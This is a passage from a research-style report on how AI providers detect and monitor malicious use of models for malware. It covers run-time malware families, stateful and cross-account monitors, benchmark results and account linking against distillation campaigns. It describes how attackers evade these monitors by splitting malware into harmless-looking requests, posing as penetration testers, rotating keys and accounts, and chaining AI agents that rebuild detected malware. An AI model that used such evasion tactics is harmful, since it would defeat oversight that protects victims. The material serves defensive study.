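Better recognition of code would still leave the problem of dual-use code, which serves defenders and administrators as well as attackers. Three common components of malware show why:

- A loader brings another program into memory and starts it. Ordinary software uses loaders for plug-ins, and attackers use them to start malware on a victim's computer.
- An archiver packs many files into one. An administrator may need one for backups, and a thief may use one to prepare stolen documents for copying.
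- A browser-data parser reads what a browser has stored, such as history and saved passwords. It can help someone move to a new browser or help an investigator examine a seized computer. It is also a central part of a password stealer.

Suppose 1,000 customers send the same request for a browser-data parser and receive the same code. Ten of them intend to rob other people. A classifier that reads only the request and the answer has to give all 1,000 exchanges the same score, so the provider must either refuse 990 harmless customers or help ten thieves. A larger classifier or more training data would not change this, because the text does not reveal the customers' intentions.

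Data on real attackers shows that ordinary components matter. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 of the accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. Archiving collected data was one of five techniques that were three to five times as common among the highest-risk account holders as among all 832. A request for an archiver is still not suspicious in itself. The study includes no harmless customers, who presumably ask for archivers far more often than attackers do.

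The dual-use objection is weaker when the conversation contains other evidence. A customer may name a victim, ask for a ransom note or ask for the program to evade antivirus software. A complete password stealer also combines functions that a legitimate tool would rarely need together. But a customer who asks for one component at a time can avoid revealing any of this, and anyone can falsely claim a legitimate purpose.

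Providers also care about harm that users don't intend. Guru and colleagues describe an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding tool and accidentally produces an attack program that can spread by itself. Their risk score therefore adds together the evidence about the user, the model's contribution and the possible damage. Multiplying the three would give a score of zero whenever there was no malicious intent, however dangerous the program was.

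Providers can avoid some questions about intent by blocking whole categories of work that have little legitimate use. Anthropic's account of Fable 5's safeguards divides cyber requests into four groups. Its terms include "exploit", which means code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and "penetration test", which means an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
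| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Ransomware, password stealers, malware loaders, hiding from antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration tests, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, although the safety margin blocks a large fraction |
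| Benign | Debugging, writing secure code, analysing malware, managing security updates | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Anthropic puts a capability in the first category if it helps attackers far more than defenders. Under that rule, the provider can refuse to write a password stealer without knowing who asked for it. The rule also denies help to some defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as copying data out of a network, and says that it may revise the list.

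A classifier works best on complete malicious programs. It is less useful for parts of programs, because a general-purpose archiver isn't prohibited, and a few lines that load a plug-in may look like a malware loader. The provider may need to see the customer's other requests to tell what a part is for.

A provider can also verify who its customers are and give approved defenders broader access. OpenAI's tests of Daybreak Blue, its programme for approved security work, give some idea of how much useful work the standard safeguards prevent. On tasks that involved writing an exploit to confirm that a flaw was real, Astra's completion rate rose from 2.4% with standard access to 92% with Daybreak Blue. On simulated attacks of the kind companies commission to test their defences, it rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. The extra access still had limits, since Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in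 a separate test of advanced cyber tasks.

Verifying customers gives a provider evidence about them that the code can't contain, but it doesn't show what a customer will do with each program. OpenAI's list of threats includes criminals who take over a trusted account and approved users who go beyond the work they are permitted to do.

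## What can a provider see when malware queries a model as it runs?

In the cases so far, an operator gets a program from a model and then uses it against someone. Some malware instead queries a model on its own once it is on a victim's computer, and runs the code or commands it gets back. This is the form of AI misuse most like the polymorphic viruses of the 1990s, with the model in place of the mutation engine.

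Defenders have one advantage against malware that queries a hosted model that they lacked against polymorphic viruses. A polymorphic virus carried its engine with it, so nobody could stop the engine from producing new copies. Malware that relies on a hosted model has to send the provider a request every time it needs new code, and the provider can refuse to answer.

### PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL

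In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described five malware families with new AI features. One, FRUITSHELL, only contains text meant to mislead security products that use AI. The other four query a model as they run.

| Malware | What the model does | Who receives the requests | Google's assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrites the malware's own code | Google | Experimental |
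| PROMPTSTEAL, also called LameHug | Writes commands that collect documents and system information | Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models | Seen in real operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Searches the victim's computer for login secrets | The provider of whichever AI tool the victim has installed | Seen in real operations |
| PromptLock | Writes scripts that find, copy and encrypt files | Nobody, because the model runs locally | Experimental |

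Google found PROMPTFLUX in early June 2025. It is a Windows script that runs a decoy installer to hide its activity and tries to spread through removable drives and shared network folders. One of its modules periodically requests antivirus-evasion code from Gemini. Another version requested a complete rewrite of the script every hour. Each rewrite had to keep the decoy, the API key and the instructions for requesting the next rewrite, because a copy without the key or the instructions could not change again.

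Google judged PROMPTFLUX to be experimental and unable to compromise a victim's device or network. Its author had switched off the function that would have updated the script, and had limited how often the script could call Gemini. Google disabled the assets associated with the malware and used what it learned to strengthen its classifiers and Gemini.

In June 2025, Google found that APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, was using PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. It was the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation. According to Cato Networks (2025), a security company, Ukrainian officials received the malware in emails that seemed to come from government ministries.

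PROMPTSTEAL was disguised as an image generator. While the victim tried it out, it requested Windows commands from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model that Hugging Face hosts. The malware ran the commands without checking them and sent the results to the attackers. Google had cut off PROMPTFLUX but could not do the same to PROMPTSTEAL, because PROMPTSTEAL sent its requests to another company.

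The model contributed only modestly, since a programmer could have written the same commands into the malware beforehand. Cato Networks judged PROMPTSTEAL to be a proof of concept, but APT28 apparently kept developing it, because Google later found new samples with changes.

### What the malware has to carry

Malware that queries a model needs a way to reach it and a prompt to send, and both may stay the same from copy to copy even when the model returns different code or commands each time.

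PROMPTFLUX stored one API key in its code, and every rewritten copy would have used that key. If Google had suspended the key, the copies would have stopped changing, though an antivirus company might still have needed a separate signature for each existing copy. Losing access to its model would have disrupted PROMPTSTEAL more, because it depended on the model for its commands.

Suspending one key does not always stop the malware. Cato Networks estimated that APT28 used about 270 Hugging Face access tokens, which serve the same purpose as API keys, and Google thinks the group probably stole them. But APT28's malware, PROMPTSTEAL, stored the text of its requests. If Hugging Face had known that text, it could have found the other tokens by searching its traffic for the same wording.

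Automated requests may also follow a regular schedule. If the hourly version of PROMPTFLUX had infected 1,000 computers, Google would have received 24,000 requests a day with the same API key and the same instructions. A popular app with fixed instructions would produce a similar pattern, so Google would have had to read the requests to tell the difference. Their contents would have been revealing, because each request presumably had to include the current version of the malware for the model to rewrite it.

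The victim's employer may notice the requests too. Splunk's *Analytics Story*, a guide to detecting LameHug, recommends looking for Python programs that contact Hugging Face, because this is unusual on most company networks. Such traffic would be a much weaker clue at a company whose programmers use Hugging Face every day.

### Searching files for keys and prompts

*LABScon25 Replay*, by Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, describes how their team at the security company SentinelOne used stored keys and prompts to find malware. The team searched VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for many antivirus engines to check.

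In one search, researchers looked for API keys in a year of uploads. Each provider's keys have a recognisable structure (OpenAI's, for example, contain an encoded identifier), so the researchers wrote rules to match those structures. They found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. In *LLM Malware In the Wild*, Delamotte reports that some of the files were fully functional malware that used commercial models to write phishing emails, sort victims or generate code on the victim's device.

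Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* describes most of the files as non-malicious leaks, meaning that they exposed somebody's key but were not malware. A stored key is therefore a reason to investigate a file but poor evidence that the file is malicious.

The researchers also searched programs for stored prompts and had a small language model judge whether each prompt had a malicious purpose. This helped them find previously unidentified malware, including MalTerminal, a Windows program that used OpenAI's GPT-4. The Hacker News (2025) reports that MalTerminal let its user choose between ransomware and a reverse shell, which gives an attacker remote control of a computer.

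MalTerminal may be the oldest known malware that queries a model as it runs. TechRadar's *Hackers are using GPT-4 to build a virtual assistant* reports that it sent requests to an OpenAI address that closed in late 2023, so it must predate the closure. SentinelOne found no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack. It may have been a proof of concept or a tool for authorised security tests.

Alongside MalTerminal, the researchers found a defensive tool called FalconShield, which used a GPT model to check Python files and write malware reports. A search for suspicious words would have flagged both programs because FalconShield's prompts were also about malware, so the small language model had to classify each prompt by its purpose. This is the same dual-use problem, but somewhat easier because a stored prompt often describes the task explicitly.

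Both searches begin with a kind of signature matching, which works here because it targets the parts of the malware that don't change, much as early scanners targeted the decryption routine. A provider could do more with the results than SentinelOne, which had the file and the key but no record of how anyone had used the key. The provider that issued the key can look up the account and its requests, and revoke the key if the account is involved in an attack.

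### Harmless requests and other people's keys

A prompt stored in malware may contain nothing that a classifier would flag. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described HONESTCUE, malware that requested the source code of a small program from Gemini and ran the result in memory without saving it as a file. The program downloaded and started another piece of malware. Ordinary installers also download and start other programs, and Google thought that people who didn't know where the prompt came from would be unlikely to consider it malicious.

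Such a prompt can still serve as a signature. Once an antivirus company has found a sample of the malware, the provider can search for the exact prompt stored in it, even if a classifier would correctly score that prompt as harmless. This would work even though the model's answers were all different, because the provider would be matching the request. According to Google, HONESTCUE was probably still a proof of concept by one person or a small group.

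Malware can also use model output that contains no code. PROMPTSPY, an Android program that Google Threat Intelligence Group analysed in May 2026, sent Gemini a description of the phone's screen. Gemini returned the positions to tap or swipe, which the malware used to keep itself in the phone's list of recent apps. A classifier trained to recognise malicious code would find no such code in a list of screen positions.

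The PROMPTSPY malware had a fixed prompt but added the goal separately. Its operators could replace its Gemini keys remotely, so suspending one key might have interrupted it only briefly. Google disabled the assets associated with the malware and found no apps containing it on Google Play.

Some malware can use the victim's own access to a model. QUIETVAULT runs AI tools that it finds on the victim's computer. *NIK C2 Malware Can Use Victims’ OpenAI Keys for AI Queries* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another program that can fall back on victims' keys. As with any stolen key, suspending the account would punish the victim, but the provider could warn them of a probable infection.

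An attacker can also avoid depending on a single provider. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, which queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before it chooses its next action. It can keep working if one becomes unavailable. Any of the four providers might recognise the requests, but to stop the malware by cutting off its access, that provider would have to alert the other three.

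By late 2026, attackers were also using systems that acted more independently. Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that one AI framework attacked known software flaws without human input. Google Threat Intelligence Group described a wider move from basic prompting to frameworks in which several AI agents work together. Such an agent probably has to send a long, varied series of requests, so a provider may find less repeated text in its traffic than in that of a script with one stored prompt.

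### How often this malware reaches victims

Most known examples seem never to have reached a victim. For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and searched the company's records for each one. Only 12, or 3%, had appeared on customers' computers. Most of the others were research code, files that companies had uploaded to test their defences, or ordinary malware that used the name of an AI product as bait.

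The company's products raised alerts for all 12 using the same methods that catch other malware, such as examining what the files did or flagging an unfamiliar publisher's signature. Unit 42 concluded that AI had changed how people wrote the malware but not how it behaved when it ran.

These figures are weak evidence about malware that queries a model as it runs. Unit 42 included any sample with a link to AI, and it described none of the 12 files as querying a model at run time. Seven of them were versions of FunkSec, ransomware probably written with help from a language model. The records from customers' computers also end in June 2025, the month Google found PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL.

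A more basic problem is that Unit 42 searched by file hash, so it would have missed any copy that had rewritten itself. This method works for ordinary malware but would undercount self-rewriting malware, which PROMPTFLUX's author was trying to build.

### Models without a provider

A provider can't see these queries if the malware uses a model on the victim's computer or on a machine that the attacker controls. The best-known example is PromptLock, which the antivirus company ESET (2025) reported after finding samples on VirusTotal. PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, through software for running models locally. The model wrote scripts that listed the victim's files, copied selected ones and encrypted data. OpenAI would have received no requests and had no API key to suspend.

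ESET called PromptLock the first known AI-powered ransomware, although MalTerminal, which also offered ransomware, appears to be older. ESET had not seen PromptLock in any attack and suspected it was a proof of concept. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* confirms that Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at New York University's engineering school, built it with colleagues as a research prototype called Ransomware 3.0. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* adds that the program doesn't work outside a laboratory.

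Malware that uses a local model leaves the provider no evidence, but other defenders may still find some. PromptLock, for example, contained its prompts, so an antivirus company could search for them in the file. The model itself is also hard to download to a victim's computer unnoticed, since even at half a byte per parameter, a model with 20 billion parameters takes up 10 gigabytes. An attacker can run the model elsewhere, but the malware then has to contact that machine, and network defences may detect the connection.

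A provider that hosts an open-weight model can monitor the requests malware sends to it, even if someone else made the model. PROMPTSTEAL, for example, used an open-weight model through Hugging Face, which could examine its requests.

The best open-weight models are now some months behind the best hosted ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on one independent index in early December 2026. That gap matters little for malware like PROMPTSTEAL and PromptLock, which used much smaller models (about 32 billion and 20 billion parameters) to generate short, simple code.

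The maker of an open-weight model has to limit misuse before it publishes the parameters. Moonshot tried to do this by removing material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal reversed only about a sixth of the increase from the old model to the new one.

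Some of the remaining ability probably comes from general programming skill, which Moonshot would not want to remove. For example, PROMPTSTEAL requested commands that listed a computer's settings and copied documents into a folder, and a model can learn to write both from ordinary guides for administrators. Removing attack material from training may make a model worse at finding or exploiting software flaws, but is unlikely to stop it from writing commands like these.

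## What does a sequence of requests show that a single output does not?

Parts of a malicious program often have harmless uses, so a customer's series of requests can reveal more than any one of them. For example, OpenAI linked a group of accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups in October 2025. Its models had refused plainly malicious requests, and the operator had mostly asked for components instead. These included code to read passwords and cookies stored in a browser, scripts to archive files and send them elsewhere, and a tool to upload files to a Telegram bot. OpenAI described such outputs as "not inherently malicious", but together they do most of what a password stealer does.

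The operator used a small number of accounts and worked on the same code across successive conversations. OpenAI considered this a sign of ongoing development rather than occasional testing. Persistence is weak evidence by itself, since honest programmers also return to the same program for weeks. Here it suggested that the operator meant to use the parts, and the combination of parts suggested their intended purpose.

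### Scoring requests and judging them together

Stateful monitoring keeps a memory of a user's earlier requests and judges them together. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested a simple version:

1. A small classifier scores each prompt for harm.
2. For each user, the monitor stores the prompts with the highest scores so far, up to a maximum of 30.
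3. When the user sends a new prompt, a language model acting as a judge reads the stored prompts, starting with the most suspicious.
4. If the judge decides that the prompts add up to misuse, the provider refuses the user's later requests.

Storing the highest-scoring prompts works better than storing the most recent ones, because ordinary requests would soon push the revealing ones out of a list of recent prompts. Suppose a customer sends 400 requests over two months, including one for a browser-data parser in the first week and one for a file uploader in the last. Neither request alone would justify a ban, but if both are among the 30 highest-scoring prompts, the judge can read them together.

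The researchers needed test questions that safety-trained models would refuse and weak models could not answer. They generated 4,800 candidates and kept 50 biology questions and some cybersecurity questions. Simulated harmful users mixed harmless prompts with prompts that each covered a small part of one of these questions. Simulated harmless users sent only prompts based on questions that models normally answer. Each user had a history of 10 to 400 prompts.

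The study measured detection by AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the detector's threshold changes. AUC equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Judge | AUC for single prompts | AUC for users, with stored prompts |
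| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters and extra training on similar attacks | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The smaller model did better on single prompts, presumably because of its extra training. Without that training, its AUC was only 0.60. The larger model gained much more from the stored prompts. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues attribute this to its greater ability to learn from material in its prompt, which a judge needs to connect 30 separate requests.

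Even a classifier with an AUC of 0.86 can have poor precision if harmful requests are rare. When harmful users sent mostly harmless prompts, precision fell, and the false positive rate rose significantly for every classifier in the study. One likely reason is that every customer, even an honest security engineer, has a stored list of their 30 most suspicious prompts. If only five of an attacker's 400 prompts are harmful, at least 25 of the prompts on the attacker's list are harmless, and the list may look much like the engineer's.

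The test used multiple-choice questions, so the results may differ for customers developing software. It also assumed that each user kept one stable account, which some operators avoid.

### Comparing requests from many accounts

A second case from October 2025 shows why one account's history may not be enough to reveal misuse. OpenAI banned a group of accounts whose Korean-speaking operators were trying to develop malware. Each account seemed to focus on one task, such as setting up a VPN server or converting browser extensions for Apple's Safari. Many were active in narrow time windows. An investigator who looked at only one account might have seen an ordinary software project.

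In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that compares requests from all users as they arrive. An ordinary monitor first scores each request. Software then converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and adds it to the nearest cluster of earlier requests. To save time, the software compares the new request with each cluster's centre instead of with every earlier request.

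Most requests don't trigger a review. A language model reviews the most suspicious requests in a cluster if the new request looks suspicious by itself, or if enough moderately suspicious requests have accumulated from different sessions, even when none of them would trigger a review alone.

The researchers hid simulated cyberattacks among harmless conversations about coding and using the web, splitting each attack across many separate conversations. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

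| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

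The stateful monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier and added almost no delay to 99% of requests. But its advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew very large, and a major provider presumably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues say the method does not solve the problem, because a determined attacker can still hide evidence.

Six people spent two months trying to defeat the monitor, and it also proved useful against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules. The testers reused variations of the same jailbreak across new sessions and user names, so the evidence against them accumulated. An operator may likewise use similar requests to generate outputs that are all different.

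In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) assumed that the provider has no reliable information about who sent a request. They trained a model to give similar embeddings to requests that serve the same malicious purpose, even if their subjects differ. This risks grouping innocent people with attackers, so a second model, which they left unchanged, checks for ordinary similarity of subject. The system detected more than 76% of malicious goals that were absent from its training data, with a false positive rate below 0.2%. This false positive rate is much lower than in the table, but the tests are hard to compare because Sun and colleagues took their malicious goals from general collections of harmful requests, whereas Brown, Bhargav and colleagues used difficult cybersecurity tasks.

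### Flagging misuse at the right moment

A monitor can identify the right user too late to prevent harm. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measured this by testing 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 simulated records of AI agents at work. An agent is a model that carries out a task by using tools such as email or a command line. When a user had divided a harmful task into innocent-looking steps, the monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95.

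The results were much worse when the researchers counted only flags that came at the right time. The acceptable period began when the agent first committed to something harmful and ended when it carried out the user's overall goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends stolen data to the attacker at message 68, so a flag at message 1 would be too early and one at message 71 would be too late. All the monitors did poorly on the divided tasks by this measure.

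A late flag can still justify a ban or help the provider warn a victim. An early flag is harder to act on, because the provider would be interrupting a customer before it had good evidence of misuse. The high AUC doesn't reflect either problem, because a flag anywhere in the record counts in the monitor's favor.

### Summarising a user's activity

Thirty prompts may not represent months of work, but a model can't read months of full conversations at once. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic handles this. A model first summarizes each exchange, reducing what may be hundreds of thousands of tokens to a few hundred. The summary covers what the user wanted and any real-world effects. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single prompt, so a model can then write a report on the user's overall activity.

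The report includes a harm rating and cites representative exchanges. If the rating is high enough, a human reviewer reads the report, checks the cited exchanges and a random sample of prompts, and decides whether the user has broken the rules.

Anthropic developed the method for a feature, launched in October 2024, that lets Claude operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The click looks the same in both cases, so only the user's wider activity shows the difference.

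The summarising model receives a list of known harms and instructions to flag other plainly harmful activity. It flagged attempts to buy components and ingredients for explosives, which the list did not explicitly cover. An ordinary classifier is less likely to do this because its developers train it on particular kinds of harm.

Anthropic's reviewers rated 96% of the summaries of single exchanges accurate enough to decide whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. Sumers and colleagues found the reports on whole users "highly reliable" but harder to measure, and did not report recall for those reports. Omissions could matter in malware cases, because a summary that mentions "a file utility" may leave out the one detail that reveals its purpose.

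*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested the same approach outside Anthropic. Summarising in two stages improved the detection of harmful computer use. As with the stored prompts, a monitor based on the stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, benefited more from the combined evidence than one based on the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Patterns that nobody was looking for

Hierarchical summarisation usually examines one user at a time, whereas Anthropic's Clio system looks for patterns across many users (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). A model describes each conversation, for example by its topic or the user's task. Software converts the descriptions into embeddings and groups similar ones. A model then titles and summarises each group and arranges the groups into broader categories for analysts to explore.

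Running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs about $49. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, it recovered the correct categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing.

Clio suits the problem of unique outputs because it groups conversations by meaning. If a thousand conversations each produced a different password stealer, their descriptions would still be nearly the same. Tamkin and colleagues report that Clio grouped several real attempts at abuse that a simpler search for matching text would have missed because of their format.

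In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules. When staff investigated, they found automated, coordinated abuse and removed the accounts.

Clio also helps Anthropic find errors in its classifiers. Analysts look for groups of conversations that the classifiers often flag but another model rates as harmless, and for groups where the reverse is true. They found that the classifiers wrongly flagged some programming questions related to security and often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

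However, Clio needs many similar conversations to form a group, so it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. It also cannot establish what a customer intends. Anthropic treats its results as leads and does not automatically ban accounts based on them.

### Which activities mark the most dangerous attackers

Account histories can also help a provider decide which attackers to investigate first. Guru and colleagues studied 832 banned accounts, summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They recorded 13,873 actions involving 482 techniques and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100.

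About two-thirds of the 832 accounts had developed malware, so this did little to distinguish them. Only 54 had used Claude for lateral movement, which means moving from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all the accounts, and Guru and colleagues found no other technique that predicted high risk nearly as well.

The number of techniques an account used was only weakly correlated with its risk score. The correlation was 0.27, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one, so differences in the number of techniques accounted for only about 7% of the variation in scores.

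The score appears to give activities such as lateral movement particularly heavy weight, which may partly explain the finding about lateral movement. Like requests for archivers, lateral movement may not distinguish attackers from administrators, who connect to other computers on their own networks every day.

Attackers also changed the kinds of help they requested during the year. The technique category that includes malware development became 12% less common in the second half, while searches for user accounts in victims' systems became 8.9% more common. If this trend continues, providers will have fewer complete malicious programs to recognise and more live attacks to follow.

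Providers may be able to follow those attacks quite closely. About 80% of the account holders had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands as well as write code. The results of those commands normally go back to the model as input for its next step, so the provider can see them too.

### Two espionage campaigns

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases. Its software divided the attacks into small technical tasks for separate instances of Claude, and each task looked legitimate in isolation. The operators also claimed to be employees of security companies testing their clients' defences.

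The group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, relied mainly on publicly available security tools, so an output classifier would have found little new malware. The pattern of requests was more revealing. At the campaign's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, with several operations per second, faster than a human operator could have sustained. Claude also received far more data than it wrote, which Anthropic took as further evidence that Claude was analysing stolen information. Honest companies also run fast agents that read large amounts of data, so a provider would need to combine these signs with other evidence.

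GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 in Guru and colleagues' study, although it used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk account holders used. The researchers attribute the score to how the group's software linked the techniques into an attack that needed little human direction.

GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group whose agents rebuilt any malware that security products detected, depended more on its own tools. In the past, a new signature slowed such a group down, because its programmers had to change the malware before they could safely use it again. GTG-20006 automated that work, and its human operators mainly stepped in to refine the agents' instructions.

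Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back to defenders, and that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around traditional detections faster than defenders can produce them. The case is less informative about behavioural detection, in which many security products monitor what programs do, than about signatures, because Anthropic does not specify which kind of detection the agents were evading each time.

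This rebuilding may look distinctive to a provider. The agents presumably have to supply the existing program, explain that a security product detected it, and request changes, then do the same for the next version. Honest developers sometimes do this too when antivirus software flags their program by mistake, but they have less reason to repeat it across a set of implants and password stealers.

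A provider may also learn the history of a campaign from an agent's prompts. Anthropic describes another espionage group, GTG-10007, that saved target lists, stolen login details and standing instructions so that its agents could resume work in a new session. If the agents load those records into a prompt, the provider can read about earlier stages of the campaign, even if it did not link those stages when they happened.

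### What first raised the alarm

These cases show that sequences of requests helped investigators understand an operation. They are weaker evidence that a sequence can reveal an operation nobody suspected, because the companies seldom disclose which signal first alerted them.

Anthropic makes the clearest statement about this in its account of the group GTG-1002, writing that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". This suggests that a monitor responded to activity as it accumulated, but Anthropic does not identify the monitor or say how much activity was necessary. The group had launched its campaign by the time of detection, and Anthropic needed another ten days to map the campaign's full extent, banning accounts as it found them.

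In its account of GTG-20006, Anthropic describes the rebuilding but does not say whether it led to the group's discovery. OpenAI noticed the Russian-speaking operator's repeated work on the same code, but it also saw the Telegram posts, and either could have come first. Guru and colleagues say that automated safeguards and investigators found the 832 accounts, but not how many each found.

Anthropic does say that a propaganda case in the Central African Republic began with a tip from an outside research group. An investigator following up a tip already knows which activity to examine, whereas a monitor has to find it among all the provider's traffic. After the GTG-1002 campaign, Anthropic began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early, which suggests that its existing monitors had reacted later than it wanted.

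## Can accounts be linked when the operator keeps changing them?

An operator who opens a new account for every request never builds up a suspicious history on any one account. The provider then needs account linking, which is inferring from shared traces that several accounts belong to the same operator. These traces come from how the operator pays, connects and behaves, so they can link a thousand password stealers that have no code in common.

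Providers have linked very large groups of accounts, mostly when companies were copying a model's abilities. Malware developers send far fewer requests, and there is much less evidence about how well linking works against them.

### What accounts can have in common

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) mentions all the traces in this table. Each of them also has harmless explanations.

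| Shared trace | What it may mean | Harmless explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment method | One person or company pays for several accounts | An employer pays for its staff |
| Network address | The requests come from one place or pass through one server | Colleagues share an office connection, or strangers use the same privacy service |
| Request metadata, the technical details that accompany a request | The same software or person sent the requests | Many customers use the same popular tool |
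| Timing | The accounts start, stop or take turns together | The customers work the same hours |
| Similar tasks | The accounts are working on one project | Students have the same assignment |

One shared trace is weak evidence because a provider has so many accounts to compare. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If one unrelated pair in a million shares a trace by chance, the provider will find about 500,000 false links. Requiring a second trace that is equally rare and independent of the first would reduce the expected number to less than one. But traces often aren't independent. Colleagues may share an address, a company card and working hours, so the provider also needs evidence that the accounts did something wrong.

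Providers can link accounts in chains. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares a network address with C, the provider may group all three even though A and C have nothing in common. This helps expose an operator who changes cards and addresses at different times, but one wrong link can merge an attacker's accounts with a stranger's.

Linking can make a weak classifier much more useful. Suppose an operator requests each of the thousand password stealers from a different account, and a classifier flags only ten. If the provider can link those ten accounts to the other 990, it can ban them all without recognising another program, although the operator keeps the programs.

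A provider can also use these traces to limit how many accounts one person opens. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) reports that in early November 2026 OpenAI began limiting how many paid accounts could share a device or payment card.

### Campaigns to copy Claude

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and AI companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges.

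Individual requests often looked harmless. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which any business might send. The prompt became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

The evidence differed by company. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, had identical traffic patterns and coordinated their timing, apparently to spread the work and avoid detection. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made the campaign harder to recognise as a single operation, but request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic identified MiniMax from metadata and from the servers and networks it used, then compared the timing of the requests with MiniMax's published product plans. When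 Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic had "high confidence" in all three attributions, and other companies that had seen the same operators confirmed some of them. Anthropic does not say which metadata it used, which is understandable because that information could help operators avoid detection. Its report is good evidence that accounts can be linked on a large scale, but it gives neither recall nor a false positive rate.

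Most of the traffic came from MiniMax, with more than 13 million exchanges, and Moonshot, with more than 3.4 million. DeepSeek had just over 150,000, or about 1% of the total, yet Anthropic traced its accounts to specific researchers. A campaign therefore doesn't need millions of exchanges to leave usable traces, although 150,000 is still far more than someone would typically use to write a program.

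Banning accounts did not end the campaigns. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted more campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February. Alibaba ran the largest, which involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic had linked thousands of accounts, but evidently not all those available to Alibaba.

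### Four requests per user

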